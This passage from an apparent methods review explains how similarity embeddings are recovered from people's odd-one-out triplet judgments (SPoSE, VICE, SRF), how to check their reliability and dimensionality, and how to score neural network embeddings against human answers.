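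For a harder test, they refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of the 48 objects mentioned earlier, then predicted the answers to every triplet of those objects. The model had to infer how similar two of these objects were only from how each compared with objects outside the 48. It got 59.2% of the answers right. Its predicted similarities for pairs correlated at 0.90 with the shares from judges' answers, compared with 0.39 for the text-based lists. The correlation can be this high even though many single predictions are wrong, because each share averages about 115 answers. Mahner and colleagues call the judges' similarities for these 48 objects ratings, but Zheng and colleagues obtained them by counting triplet answers. The test therefore shows that the model generalises to new pairs, but not that another way of asking would give the same similarities.

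SPoSE had less of an advantage in comparisons that used other tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the embedding could predict people's judgements of how typical an object is of its category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a chicken. The correlation was 0.69 for weapons and 0.62 for vegetables but −0.14 for animals. The median over nine categories was 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the text-based lists. When the researchers assigned 318 objects to 23 categories by their nearest neighbour, both methods got 84.6% right. The triplet answers seem to add most about properties that text contains little information on, such as an object's shape or colour.

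### More answers, more dimensions

The number of dimensions kept growing as Zheng and colleagues added data, even after accuracy had levelled off. Hebart and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the number of dimensions they got from subsets of 100,000 to 1.4 million answers. The curve levelled off at 67.5 dimensions (95% confidence interval 62 to 75) and predicted about 66.5 for 4.5 to 5 million answers. After collecting the 4.7 million answers, they ran SPoSE 72 times from different random starts and kept the run whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the others. That run had 66 dimensions.

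Several of the added dimensions were splits of old ones. For example, plants and the colour green had shared a dimension and were now separate. Accuracy did not improve (64.1%, compared with 64.6% for the older embedding), and the ceilings for the new data were 67.7% and 68.7%. The new embedding was better at capturing differences among similar objects. Hebart and colleagues tested both embeddings on eight sets of similarity ratings that other researchers had collected within single categories, such as animals, vegetables or vehicles, and the new one predicted seven of them better. The average correlation rose by 0.04, which is modest for a tripling of the data.

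Most of the remaining error probably comes from differences between people. When the same person answered a triplet twice, the two answers matched 86% of the time, compared with a ceiling of about 68% for predicting people in general. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so some people may have remembered their answer. Even so, more data pooled across people is unlikely to close the gap, and Hebart and colleagues suggest modelling individuals instead.

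*Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the same approach to 600 photographs of materials. It uses more than 1.8 million judgments and identifies 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

### VICE and small datasets

SPoSE has three weaknesses, which matter most when data are scarce. Its penalty grows in proportion to each value, so it shrinks the large, most important values along with the small ones. It doesn't estimate how certain each value is, and it uses an arbitrary cut-off to decide which dimensions count as empty. Muttenthaler and colleagues designed VICE to fix these problems. VICE keeps the inner product and the softmax but estimates the values differently.

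The first change is to the prior, which is what the method assumes about the values before seeing any answers. SPoSE's penalty amounts to assuming that values become steadily rarer as they get larger. But when Muttenthaler and colleagues plotted the values of the most important SPoSE dimensions, they saw a sharp peak at zero and a wide spread of larger values. VICE therefore uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, a mixture of a narrow bell curve around zero (the spike) and a wide one (the slab). This separates whether a property applies to an object at all from how strongly it applies. With the default settings, the standard deviations are 0.25 and 1, and each curve has half the weight. The probability that a value belongs to the spike is then 80% for a value of 0, 38% for 0.5, and 0.2% for 1.

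VICE also estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every value and uses them to decide which dimensions to keep. An object counts towards a dimension only if its value there has at least a 95% probability of being above zero. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a probability of 99%, which passes, while a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 84%, which fails. VICE removes any dimension with five or fewer objects that count towards it, and the fitting stops once the number of dimensions has stayed the same for many passes through the data, typically 500.

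With all 1.5 million THINGS answers, VICE was no more accurate than the older method, SPoSE, because a prior has less influence as data accumulate. With 5% of the answers, SPoSE barely beat guessing. Even with 10%, its results varied widely depending on the random start and which answers were used, while VICE's remained stable.

VICE was also more reproducible. Over 20 random starts on the full data, it kept an average of 44 dimensions, compared with 52 for SPoSE, and 87% of its dimensions had a close match in the other runs, compared with 81% for SPoSE. On the 36 foods, VICE needed 5 dimensions and SPoSE 16 for about the same accuracy, and 87% of VICE's dimensions had a close match, compared with 63% of SPoSE's. For a set of adjectives, there was no significant difference in either respect. VICE is the better choice for small datasets or for interpreting the dimensions, but with a million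 answers or more the choice makes little difference to the predictions.

### Working from the pair table

Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), Mahner and colleagues' method, uses the table of smoothed shares again. Like SPoSE, it gives each item a list of non-negative numbers, but it fits the inner products of these lists directly to the shares by minimising the squared differences. The fitting ignores blank cells, whose values are then predicted from the fitted lists. In simulations, ignoring the blank cells gave better results than first filling them with the median or with values from similar items.

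A table of shares might seem to discard too much, since it doesn't record which third items a pair met. But SPoSE also uses the answers only through the pair counts. The logarithm of the probability of all the answers is

sum over pairs of c_ij × S_ij − sum over triplets of ln(e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk)).

Only the first sum depends on the answers, while the second depends on which triplets the judges saw. If the triplets are random, every pair appears with a roughly similar mix of third items, and the table loses little information. If they are chosen adaptively, the mix could differ greatly between pairs, and fitting the answers themselves would be safer.

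SRF chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some cells in the table of shares and checking how well fits with different numbers of dimensions predict them. This test can easily go wrong because the cells depend on one another. With one dimension, the similarity of items 1 and 2 is w₁w₂. If S₁₁ is 1, S₁₂ is 0.5 and S₁₃ is 0.8, then S₂₃ must be 0.4, so hiding it tests nothing. For 1,854 items and 35 dimensions, about 64,000 well-placed pairs, or 4% of the table, would determine all the others if there were no noise. A fit with too many dimensions can then predict the hidden cells as well as a fit with the right number. Mahner and colleagues avoid this by removing some cells before the test, so that the remaining ones don't determine the hidden ones.

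On the 4.7 million THINGS answers, this procedure chose 35 dimensions, about half as many as the 66 in the SPoSE embedding. The resulting lists predicted held-out answers nearly as well as SPoSE did (63.97% compared with 64.12%), and their similarities for the 48 objects also correlated at 0.90 with people's. Mahner and colleagues report that SRF reaches 89% of the possible improvement over chance, based on the lower of the two ceilings for the new data. With the higher ceiling, the figure would be 87%.

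### Word associations

Because SRF needs only a table of similarities, it also works on data that did not come from triplets. Mahner and colleagues applied it to the Small World of Words, in which people see a cue word and write down the first three words that come to mind. The dataset has about 2.4 million responses to 8,647 cues. They scored each pair of words by how much more often the two occurred together than chance would predict, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so a score of 3 means eight times as often. Pairs that occurred together no more often than chance got zero, which left only 1.27% of all pairs with a nonzero score.

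SRF's dimensions for this network correspond to topics such as food, alcoholic drinks, physical strength and affection. To test them, Mahner and colleagues compared the predicted similarities of all 476,383 linked pairs with those of an equal number of unlinked pairs. A linked pair scored higher than an unlinked one 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95). But SRF had been fitted to a table that included these pairs, so the result measures how well a few dimensions summarise the network, not how well they predict missing links.

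Finding the links in the full network would also be much harder than telling linked from unlinked pairs in equal-sized groups. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that caught 88% of the links would also flag 12% of the unlinked pairs. Since unlinked pairs are 78 times as common, only about one flagged pair in twelve would be a real link.

The dimensions also predict ratings that were not given to SRF, which is stronger evidence that they capture meaning. Mahner and colleagues used the dimensions to predict other people's ratings of the words on nine scales. The correlations on words left out of the fitting ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how pleasant a word is.

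Odd-one-out questions can also measure associations directly by asking about them. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups judged triplets of the same 190 objects by their appearance, by their function, or by where one would find them. Each group's answers gave a separate set of similarities, whereas a question that didn't specify what to compare would have mixed the three.

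### Why 35, 49 and 66 can all fit

| Method | Answers | Dimensions | Triplet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE | 1.45 million | 49 | 63.7% |
| VICE | 1.5 million | 44 | 63.8% |
| SPoSE | 4.7 million | 66 | 64.1% |
| SRF | 4.7 million | 35 | 64.0% |

The test sets differ slightly, but the accuracies are too close to show which number of dimensions is right, partly because a narrow property decides very few triplets. Suppose 20 of the 1,854 objects are desserts. About one random triplet in 3,000 contains two or more desserts, so adding a dessert dimension could change accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, even if the model got all of those triplets right with it and all of them wrong without it. But 4.7 million answers include about 1,500 such triplets, enough to detect the dimension, while 1.45 million include fewer than 500. The number of dimensions can therefore grow with the data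 while accuracy barely changes.

The number of dimensions may also have no natural limit. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, analysed the 66-dimensional embedding for 720 of the objects and found that many of its dimensions correlate with one another. When they replaced the dimensions with uncorrelated ones, ordered by how much of the variation each explained, the amounts followed a power law, with no sudden drop to mark where the real dimensions stop. They predict that the pattern would continue well beyond 66 dimensions if researchers dropped SPoSE's constraints.

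If there is no natural number of dimensions, the number found depends on the stopping rule. SPoSE keeps a dimension if it improves the fit by more than its penalty, VICE keeps one if it clearly applies to more than five objects, and SRF adds dimensions as long as they improve predictions for held-out pairs. SRF's number is probably low partly because it is chosen after some of the data have been removed, and less data supports fewer dimensions. SRF also fits the shares directly, whereas SPoSE and VICE fit similarities that a softmax turns into probabilities, so there is no reason for the numbers to match.

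Mahner and colleagues argue that choosing a moderately wrong number of dimensions does little harm to the dimensions SRF recovers. Their proof gives only a minimum for the error, which is about 3% of the total squared size of the values when using 66 dimensions instead of 35. The actual error could be much larger, so the proof is weak support for the claim. They also warn that extra dimensions can look meaningful even when they only describe noise.

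The number of dimensions is therefore better understood as a level of detail than as a count of the properties people have in mind. An embedding with 35 dimensions is easier to read than a larger one and predicts random triplets about as well. The larger one may be needed to compare items within a category, such as two desserts or two vehicles, but only a test on triplets from a single category would show this.

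## Checking that the recovered structure can be trusted

A fitting program returns a map for any set of answers. In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) generated a million random answers about 4,000 items, and a map with enough dimensions agreed with all of them. The same map would get about half of any new random answers wrong. Agreement with the answers used for fitting therefore isn't evidence that the items have any similarity structure.

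### Accuracy on held-out triplets

Fitting the map to most of the answers and predicting the rest shows whether the map has overfit. If it matches the answers it was fitted to but predicts the held-out ones at close to chance, it has only fitted noise.

Because answers take time and money to collect, *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy* (Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann, 2022) recommends cross-validation. The researcher splits the answers into, say, ten parts, fits ten maps that each leave out one part, and averages their accuracies on the left-out parts. The researcher then fits the final map to all the answers. Repeats of the same triplet should stay in the same part, and so should the two anchored answers from one odd-one-out choice. Otherwise, a map may be tested on information that was also used to fit it.

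The accuracy is itself an estimate. If a map predicts a share p of m independent answers, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m).

A dermatology study described in a later section used 513 answers. At 72% accuracy, the standard error is 0.0198, so the 95% interval is 72% plus or minus 4 points. With only 50 anchored answers, a map that is no better than chance will score between 36% and 64% in 95% of cases.

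The formula gives too narrow an interval when answers share items, because one misplaced anchor affects the predictions for every question about it. Suppose the 513 answers come from 27 anchors with 19 answers each. If ρ is the correlation between correct predictions for the same anchor, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 18ρ). With ρ = 0.1, the margin grows from 4 points to 6.5, as if there were only about 183 answers. Shared options and judges widen it further.

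A researcher can allow for shared items by resampling items instead of answers. The researcher draws as many items as the set contains, with replacement, and weights each held-out triplet by the product of how many times each of its three items was drawn. After a thousand repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies.

### The reliability ceiling

An accuracy of 65% could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much the judges disagree. The best possible predictor always gives the most common answer to each triplet. If 80% of judges pick one item as the odd one out and 10% pick each of the others, no predictor can match more than 80% of their answers. The reliability ceiling is the average share of judges who give the most common answer, taken over all triplets. If half the triplets split 80/10/10 and the other half 40/30/30, the ceiling is 60%.

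With few repeats, the observed majority share overestimates the true ceiling. Three answers to an anchored question split 3–0 or 2–1, so the share is never below 67%. If judges are only guessing, it averages 75% with three answers, 69% with five and 58% with 25, although the true ceiling is 50%. A better method is to find the most common answer in one half of the repeats and count how often it appears in the other half. This estimate tends to be too low, because the most common answer in the first half is sometimes the wrong one. The true ceiling usually lies between the two estimates.

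Even two answers per triplet can bound the ceiling for anchored questions. If two judges agree on a share A of the triplets, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, so 75% agreement puts it between 75% and about 85%. As with Agarwal and colleagues' rabbit pictures, the ceiling is at the lower limit if judges are unanimous on some triplets and guess on the rest, and at the upper limit if all triplets are equally hard.

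In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, participants judged 1,218 triplets of 30 wood samples, a tenth of all possible anchored questions. The researchers collected four answers to each one and swapped the positions of the two options in half of them. With only four answers per triplet, the more common choice would have averaged 69% of the answers even if everyone had guessed.

A low ceiling suggests a problem with the judges or the question rather than the map. Careless judges can be a large part of the problem. In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, the researchers screened for them, removing 14% of the data in one odd-one-out task and 17% in another, and then collected replacements.

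### Too much noise or too few answers

If accuracy is well below the ceiling, the gap between training and held-out accuracy helps show why. Künstle (2024), in *Machine Learning for Psychophysical Scaling with Ordinal Comparisons*, simulated judgments of lightness and hue from known positions, varying the noise and the number of answers. Noise lowered held-out accuracy even when there were enough answers to recover the positions well. The gap tracked the error in the recovered positions much more closely than held-out accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.97 across the simulated conditions.

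The correlation is so high partly because the conditions ranged from nearly random maps to nearly perfect ones. The maps also had the correct number of dimensions. A map with too few dimensions can have a small gap and still be wrong, because it fits both sets of answers equally badly.

As a rule of thumb, Künstle suggests that a gap well above 10 points indicates too few answers and accuracy below 70% indicates a lot of noise. The 70% threshold comes from simulations of a single careful observer answering anchored questions. Crowd workers often disagree more than that, so a ceiling measured in the same study is a better standard.

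### Circular answers

Suppose a judge says that an anchor is closer to j than to k, closer to k than to l, and closer to l than to j. No map in any number of dimensions can satisfy all three answers, because each distance would have to be smaller than itself. This can happen if the judge goes by shape in one comparison, colour in the next and function in the last.

Circles can also be found without fitting anything. Kendall and Smith developed a measure for this that Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied to language models. If a judge compares all pairs of n items and item i wins s_i of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

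T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circles and T_max is the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. Suppose a judge compares five options around one anchor. One option wins all four of its comparisons, one loses all four, and the other three win two each. Then T = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1, T_max is 5, and the coefficient is 0.8.

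The coefficient depends heavily on the number of options. A judge who guesses produces circles in 25% of triads on average, however many options there are, but the average coefficient is 0.5 with five options and only 0.09 with 30. The share of circular triads is therefore easier to interpret. If a judge orders each pair correctly with probability p, the expected share is p(1 − p), or 9% for p = 0.9 and 19% for p = 0.75, so some circles are normal. A circle among the majority answers to repeated questions is a stronger warning sign, because taking the majority removes most random errors.

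Most triplet studies contain too few complete comparisons for this check. For 53 items on a flat map, the rule of 2 × nd log n gives about 840 random questions, whose answers are expected to contain only about two complete triads around a shared anchor. A researcher therefore has to plan for the check by choosing a few anchors and asking all ten comparisons among five options for each. Another check needs even fewer questions. It asks all three anchored questions about one triplet, and can detect inconsistency because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

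Pokharel and colleagues asked three small language models (7 to 8 billion parameters) which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care. Llama produced the fewest circles on all four datasets. Qwen produced the most on three of them, but its rankings agreed best between two runs that used different random samples of the pairs. Consistency within a run and stability between runs are therefore separate properties, since a judge could avoid circles by making up a new ranking for each run, or repeat the same circle in every run.

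They also found that the share of circles stayed about constant as the number of people grew. This is expected because they drew the smaller groups at random from the larger one, and a random subset has the same share on average. So a small random set of options is enough to estimate the share. The study was about priority, so it does not show how often language models give circular answers about similarity.

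### Comparing maps with Procrustes alignment

The next check is whether the map stays the same when the researcher repeats the fit from other random starts or with other subsets of the answers. They cannot compare the coordinates directly, because triplet answers don't determine a map's position, orientation or size. For example, one map might put three items at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and another might put them at (5, 5), (5, 9) and (3, 5). The second map is the first rotated by 90 degrees, doubled in size and shifted.

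Procrustes alignment removes these differences. It shifts both maps so that their centres coincide, then rescales, rotates and if necessary reflects one of them so that the sum of squared distances between matching items is as small as possible. Any remaining distance is a real difference between the maps, and in the example it is zero. To align many maps, the program fits each one to their average, recalculates the average, and repeats until nothing changes.

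With few items and many dimensions, rotation alone can make unrelated maps look similar. A useful baseline is the distance that remains after shuffling the item labels on one map. Rotation also isn't suitable for embeddings with non-negative dimensions, such as those from SPoSE, because it would destroy the dimensions. For these embeddings, the researcher matches each dimension with the most similar one in the other run. Mahner and colleagues refitted their method from 30 random starts on each dataset, and the average reliability of the dimensions was above 0.82 every time.

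If maps from different starts disagree and their losses differ, the program is getting stuck in local optima, and more starts will help. If they disagree but fit almost equally well, the answers don't determine a single map. Items whose positions change when the map is fitted to different subsets of the answers need more data. If whole clusters move relative to each other while their internal arrangement stays the same, only the distances within clusters are trustworthy.

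### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding dimensions to a map keeps raising its accuracy on the answers used to fit it, but its accuracy on held-out answers usually stops rising at the true number of dimensions. Künstle and colleagues showed this with 60 simulated items in three dimensions and 2,947 answers. Held-out accuracy was highest at three dimensions, then fell as the maps began to fit the judges' errors. The fall was smaller with more answers, and there was no visible peak when the answers were very noisy.

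They therefore replaced visual inspection with a test of whether one more dimension improves accuracy:

1. Fit maps with 1, 2, 3 and more dimensions, using ten repetitions of ten-part cross-validation, which gives 100 accuracies for each number of dimensions.
2. For each pair of neighbouring dimensions, subtract the accuracies split by split, and calculate t = mean gain / (√(1/100 + 1/9) × standard deviation of the gains).
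3. Correct for the number of tests. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on.
4. Choose the lowest number of dimensions at which adding another brings no significant gain.

The term 1/9 corrects for the 100 fits sharing most of their answers. If the average gain is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 1 point, an ordinary t-test gives t = 5, which would be very strong evidence. The corrected value is 1.4 (p ≈ 0.08), which isn't significant.

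In 81 simulations, the test found the correct number of dimensions 73% of the time, and every error was an underestimate. With little noise, it was right in 25 of 27 cases. The result is best read as a minimum, because the test can miss a real dimension if the answers are few or noisy.

Results for real observers were less clear. When Künstle and colleagues converted three people's ratings of hues into triplet answers, the test found two dimensions for each person, as expected for a colour circle. For images of a tilted surface that varied only in angle, it found one dimension for three observers, two for four and three for one. Künstle and colleagues suggest that some observers used several visual cues. They consider an error unlikely because the test never overestimated the number of dimensions in their simulations. But the experiment had eight angles and the anchor always lay between the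 other two, so there were only 56 different questions for 840 answers. The held-out answers must therefore have included questions already used for fitting, and the extra dimensions may not help predict answers to new questions.

The test is also unsuitable for large sets of everyday objects. Künstle points out that the number of items needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension. If ten points cover a line, covering a cube equally well takes 1,000. No study could have enough items to distinguish 50 dimensions from 60. When a study pools many people, the map may combine dimensions that no single person uses together.

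*Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* suggests another approach: choosing the number of dimensions at which repeated fits agree best about the answers. In its simulations with 50 points in three dimensions, the uncertainty estimated by refitting to subsets of the answers was low or lowest at the correct number of dimensions.

### What the dimension-mismatch theorems mean

Arvanitakis and colleagues prove that a map with too few dimensions can do barely better than chance at matching the answers. For any D of at least 240, there are sets of answers that some map in D dimensions satisfies perfectly, but no map with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions satisfies noticeably more than 50% of them, which is what placing the items at random on a line would achieve on average. The fraction depends on how far above 50% counts as noticeable, and the theorem does not give its value.

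The proof uses only D × n / 240 random answers for n items, which is one answer per item when D is 240. The rule of 2 × nd log n would require more than 5,000 per item. With so few answers, circles are rare, and a map with enough dimensions can satisfy every answer. The "true" dimension D in the theorem is therefore only the number of dimensions needed to fit these random answers.

Similarity judgments are rarely like this, because a few dimensions usually explain most of the answers and the others add progressively less. Leaving out the weaker ones lowers accuracy only slightly, as with the THINGS embeddings of 35 and 66 dimensions. Arvanitakis and colleagues also tested a less extreme case, with points spread evenly over a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions so that every dimension mattered equally. Maps with about 5% of the original dimensions reached around 72% accuracy. The paper also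 cites experiments on text embeddings in which randomly removing half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%, and performance fell steeply only after about 90% were removed.

Their other theorem shows that if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an accuracy noticeably above 50%, even when some map on a line satisfies nearly all the answers. The conjecture is an unproved but widely used assumption about which problems are hard to approximate. The proof uses questions that all have the same anchor, so the task is to rank the options while contradicting as few answers as possible. Under the conjecture, this is intractable for some patterns of contradictory answers.

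The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible dataset, but a fit can still succeed on a particular one. Simple methods worked in Vankadara and colleagues' simulations of ordinary judging errors. Researchers also don't need a guarantee in advance, because they can use held-out accuracy to check whether the fit succeeded.

### Uncertainty of positions

To see which positions are reliable, a researcher can run a bootstrap, which means refitting the map to many random subsets of the answers, aligning the results and measuring how much each item moves. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* describes a version with 20 maps, each fitted to 40% of the answers. The spread of these maps overstates the uncertainty of the final map, which uses all the answers. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, multiplying the spread by √(0.4/0.6) = 0.82 corrects for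 this. With subsets of 10%, the factor is one third.

The Bayesian alternative combines a prior for where items may lie with the STE formula for how likely each answer is. A program then samples many maps in proportion to how well they fit both, with no refitting needed.

Either set of maps also shows how certain a single answer is. For the answer "i is closer to j than to l", the estimated probability is

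Φ((mean distance il − mean distance ij) / (σ_il + σ_ij)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a distance across the maps and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean distances are 3 and 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1) = 84%. A researcher can then decline to draw conclusions about comparisons close to 50%.

*Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* uses "well calibrated" to mean that both kinds of uncertainty rose with noise and fell with more answers. That doesn't show that a 90% interval contains the true position 90% of the time.

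Künstle tested this after finding a flaw in the bootstrap. Procrustes alignment minimises the total distance over all items, which spreads the variation evenly between them. In simulated lightness judgments, noise increased strongly with brightness, but the aligned maps showed about the same uncertainty for every shade. Fixing one item at 0 and another at 1 instead makes those two look perfectly certain and exaggerates the uncertainty of the others.

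His solution is to keep one fitted map and measure how far each item can move before the map stops fitting the answers. The prior keeps each item near its fitted position, with a width based on the distance to its neighbours, and a sampling program explores alternative positions. Over 100 repetitions of each simulated condition, the 50%, 90% and 99% intervals contained the true positions about as often as they should when there were at least 2 × nd log₂ n answers, though in the colour simulation the intervals sometimes contained the true positions too often. With half as many answers, the intervals were unreliable because the fitted map was far from the truth.

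However, the simulations used the correct number of dimensions, and the prior can't represent an item that might belong in either of two distant places. It therefore makes sense to use this method for local differences and the bootstrap to detect larger instability. Künstle also recommends repeating the analysis with a wider prior to see whether apparent differences remain.

### Agreement with an independent measure

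A map can pass all these checks and still reflect quirks in the question's wording or display, because the held-out triplets share both. An independent measure requires a different task, preferably with different judges. Comparing two fitting methods, as Haghiri and colleagues did, is not enough, because both use the same triplet answers.

A researcher can check the map against similarity measured in another way. People can rate the similarity of pairs, as in the within-category ratings that Hebart and colleagues used to test their THINGS embedding, or sort the items into piles, in which case the measure is how often two items end up together. The researcher then calculates the rank correlation between these values and the distances on the map. The 435 pairs among 30 items are not independent observations, because pairs share items. To test the correlation, the researcher can shuffle the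 item labels a thousand times and count how often the shuffled labels give a correlation at least as strong.

Measurement error limits how high the correlation between the ratings and the map's distances can be. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the distances 0.9, the expected maximum is √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85. If the items are clustered, the correlation should also be calculated within each cluster, because any method that separates, say, colours from animals will score well on the whole set.

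### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Good fit, but held-out accuracy near chance | Random answers, or far too few | Check for careless judges, use fewer dimensions, collect more answers |
| Held-out accuracy and ceiling both low | Judges disagree or guess | Name the kind of similarity, fit groups separately |
| Accuracy below the ceiling, large gap to training accuracy | Too few answers | Ask more random triplets |
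| Accuracy below the ceiling, small gap | Too few dimensions or an unsuitable link function | Add dimensions, try another method |
| Circles among majority answers | The basis of comparison changes between questions | Name the kind of similarity, fit each kind separately |
| Maps from different starts differ in shape and loss | Local optima | Use more starts and keep the lowest loss |
| Clusters move relative to each other | Few informative answers between clusters | Interpret only distances within clusters |
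| High held-out accuracy, but little agreement with ratings or sorting | The wording or display influences the answers | Reword the question and retest with new judges |

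## Scoring model embeddings against people's answers

Triplet answers can test a model embedding directly, without a recovered map in between. The simplest test, which Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, call zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy, has four steps:

1. Run every item through the model and save its embedding.
2. For each triplet that people answered, calculate the cosine similarity of all three pairs.
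3. Find the most similar pair and predict that the third item is the odd one out.
4. Count the share of people's answers that match the prediction.

For an anchored question, the model embedding's prediction is the option with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. Chance and the reliability ceiling are the same as for a recovered embedding. But because the model embedding was not fitted to people's answers, all the answers can serve as test data.

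Here is one triplet with made-up embeddings of only two numbers: a cup at (6, 2), a mug at (5, 4) and a teaspoon at (3, 2). The cosine similarity of mug and teaspoon is

(5 × 3 + 4 × 2) / (√41 × √13) = 23 / 23.09 = 0.996.

The same calculation gives 0.965 for cup and teaspoon and 0.938 for cup and mug. Mug and teaspoon are the most similar pair, so the embedding predicts that people will pick the cup. If they pick the teaspoon, the embedding gets this triplet wrong.

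### Choices that move the score

The same three embeddings give a different prediction under other reasonable definitions of similarity:

| Measure | Cup–mug | Cup–teaspoon | Mug–teaspoon | Predicted odd one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | Cup |
| Inner product | 38 | 22 | 23 | Teaspoon |
| Distance | 2.24 | 3.00 | 2.83 | Teaspoon |
| Cosine similarity after centring | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 | Teaspoon |

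Centring means subtracting the average embedding of all the items, here assumed to be (4, 2), from each embedding. Without it, the three arrows point in nearly the same direction from the origin, so the prediction depends on small differences in angle. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* and found that centring slightly improved the match with people's answers in most cases. But the average depends on the item set, so adding items can change the prediction for an old triplet.

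Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosine similarity nearly always did as well as or better than the inner product, but the table shows that this isn't guaranteed for any single triplet.

The score also depends on which layer the embedding comes from, since a neural network computes a new embedding of the item at each layer. For image classifiers trained with the standard objective, Muttenthaler and colleagues got higher scores from the last layer, which holds one value per class, than from the layer before it. With other training objectives, the second-to-last layer was often better. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that agreement with people peaked at the final layer in every convolutional network it tested, but at the middle layers in transformers trained on images with text.

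Linhardt and colleagues also found that the pattern across layers differed between model families, and they report the best layer for each model. Choosing the best layer on the same triplets used for scoring inflates the score. With about 2,500 triplets and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.8 points. If 20 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 1.5 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors. It is easy to avoid by choosing the layer on one half of the triplets and scoring it on the other.

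To get probabilities that can be compared with how often judges disagree, the researcher divides each similarity by a temperature τ and applies the softmax from the SPoSE model. With the centred values in the table, the teaspoon has a 61% chance of being the odd one out at τ = 1, 82% at τ = 0.5 and 47% at τ = 2. Accuracy is the same in all three cases because it depends only on which similarity is largest.

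A temperature of τ = 1 is usually too high for cosine similarities. They range from −1 to 1, so even if two items have identical embeddings and the third's points in the opposite direction, the predicted probability that people pair the identical two is only 79%. People often agree more than that. Fitting τ to some of the answers corrects this, and the remaining answers can be used to test the probabilities.

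### Comparing whole similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares all the similarities at once. The researcher makes one similarity matrix from the model embedding and another from people's judgments of the same items. Each pair appears twice in a matrix, so the researcher keeps one half of each matrix, lists the values in the same order and calculates the rank correlation between the lists.

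The human matrix can come from ratings, from a model fitted to triplets or from a multi-arrangement task. In a multi-arrangement task, people move images around a screen until the distances reflect how similar the images are. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two multi-arrangement datasets, with 20 people each. One has 118 images, which form 6,903 pairs.

An anchored question compares two distances from the same item, so triplet accuracy never tests whether a cup and a mug are more alike than a dog and a wolf. RSA does test this, because it ranks all pairs together. But RSA needs a similarity value for every pair, and a correlation of 0.4 has no direct meaning in terms of people's choices. Both triplet accuracy and rank correlation ignore the size of the gaps between similarities.

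A model can score well on both measures by making only the easy distinctions in a set. Suppose people always agree in their answers about the word list that is half colours and half animals. A model that can only tell colours from animals correctly answers the three quarters of odd-one-out questions that mix the two, plus a third of the rest by guessing, so it scores 83%. Researchers should therefore also calculate both measures for colours and animals separately, as with a recovered map.

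*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two indices for comparing two embeddings. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of all anchored comparisons on which the embeddings agree. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is the same share for comparisons between two pairs with no item in common.

A small example adapted from theirs shows how the measures can differ. One embedding places four items on a line at 0, 1, 100 and 102, and another places them at 0, 1, 100 and 101. Every item ranks the other three in the same order in both, so the TSI is 1. The QSI compares the distances within the two pairs for each of the three ways to split four items into pairs. For example, the first two items are closer together than the last two in the first embedding, but the two pairs are equally close in the second.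 The embeddings agree on only one of the three splits, so the QSI is one third. The rank correlation used in RSA is 0.97, because the large distances between the two clusters dominate the ranking.

Soares and colleagues prove that both indices average one half for two unrelated embeddings without ties, whatever the number of items or dimensions. They also show that a random sample of comparisons is enough to estimate the indices. A sample of 18,445 comparisons gives an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability, whether the set has a thousand items or a million.

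That is easy with two models, which can supply any comparison, but expensive with people. When one side consists of people's answers to random anchored questions, the TSI is the same as triplet accuracy. A researcher could instead calculate the TSI between a model embedding and a recovered embedding, but errors in the recovered embedding would lower the score.

### What predicts agreement in vision models

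Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) scored a wide range of image models on the odd-one-out answers from THINGS. They expected that models better at classifying images might also represent them more like people do. The usual measure of classification is accuracy on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and triplet accuracy was only 0.099, so ImageNet accuracy explained about 1% of the variation in triplet accuracy between models.

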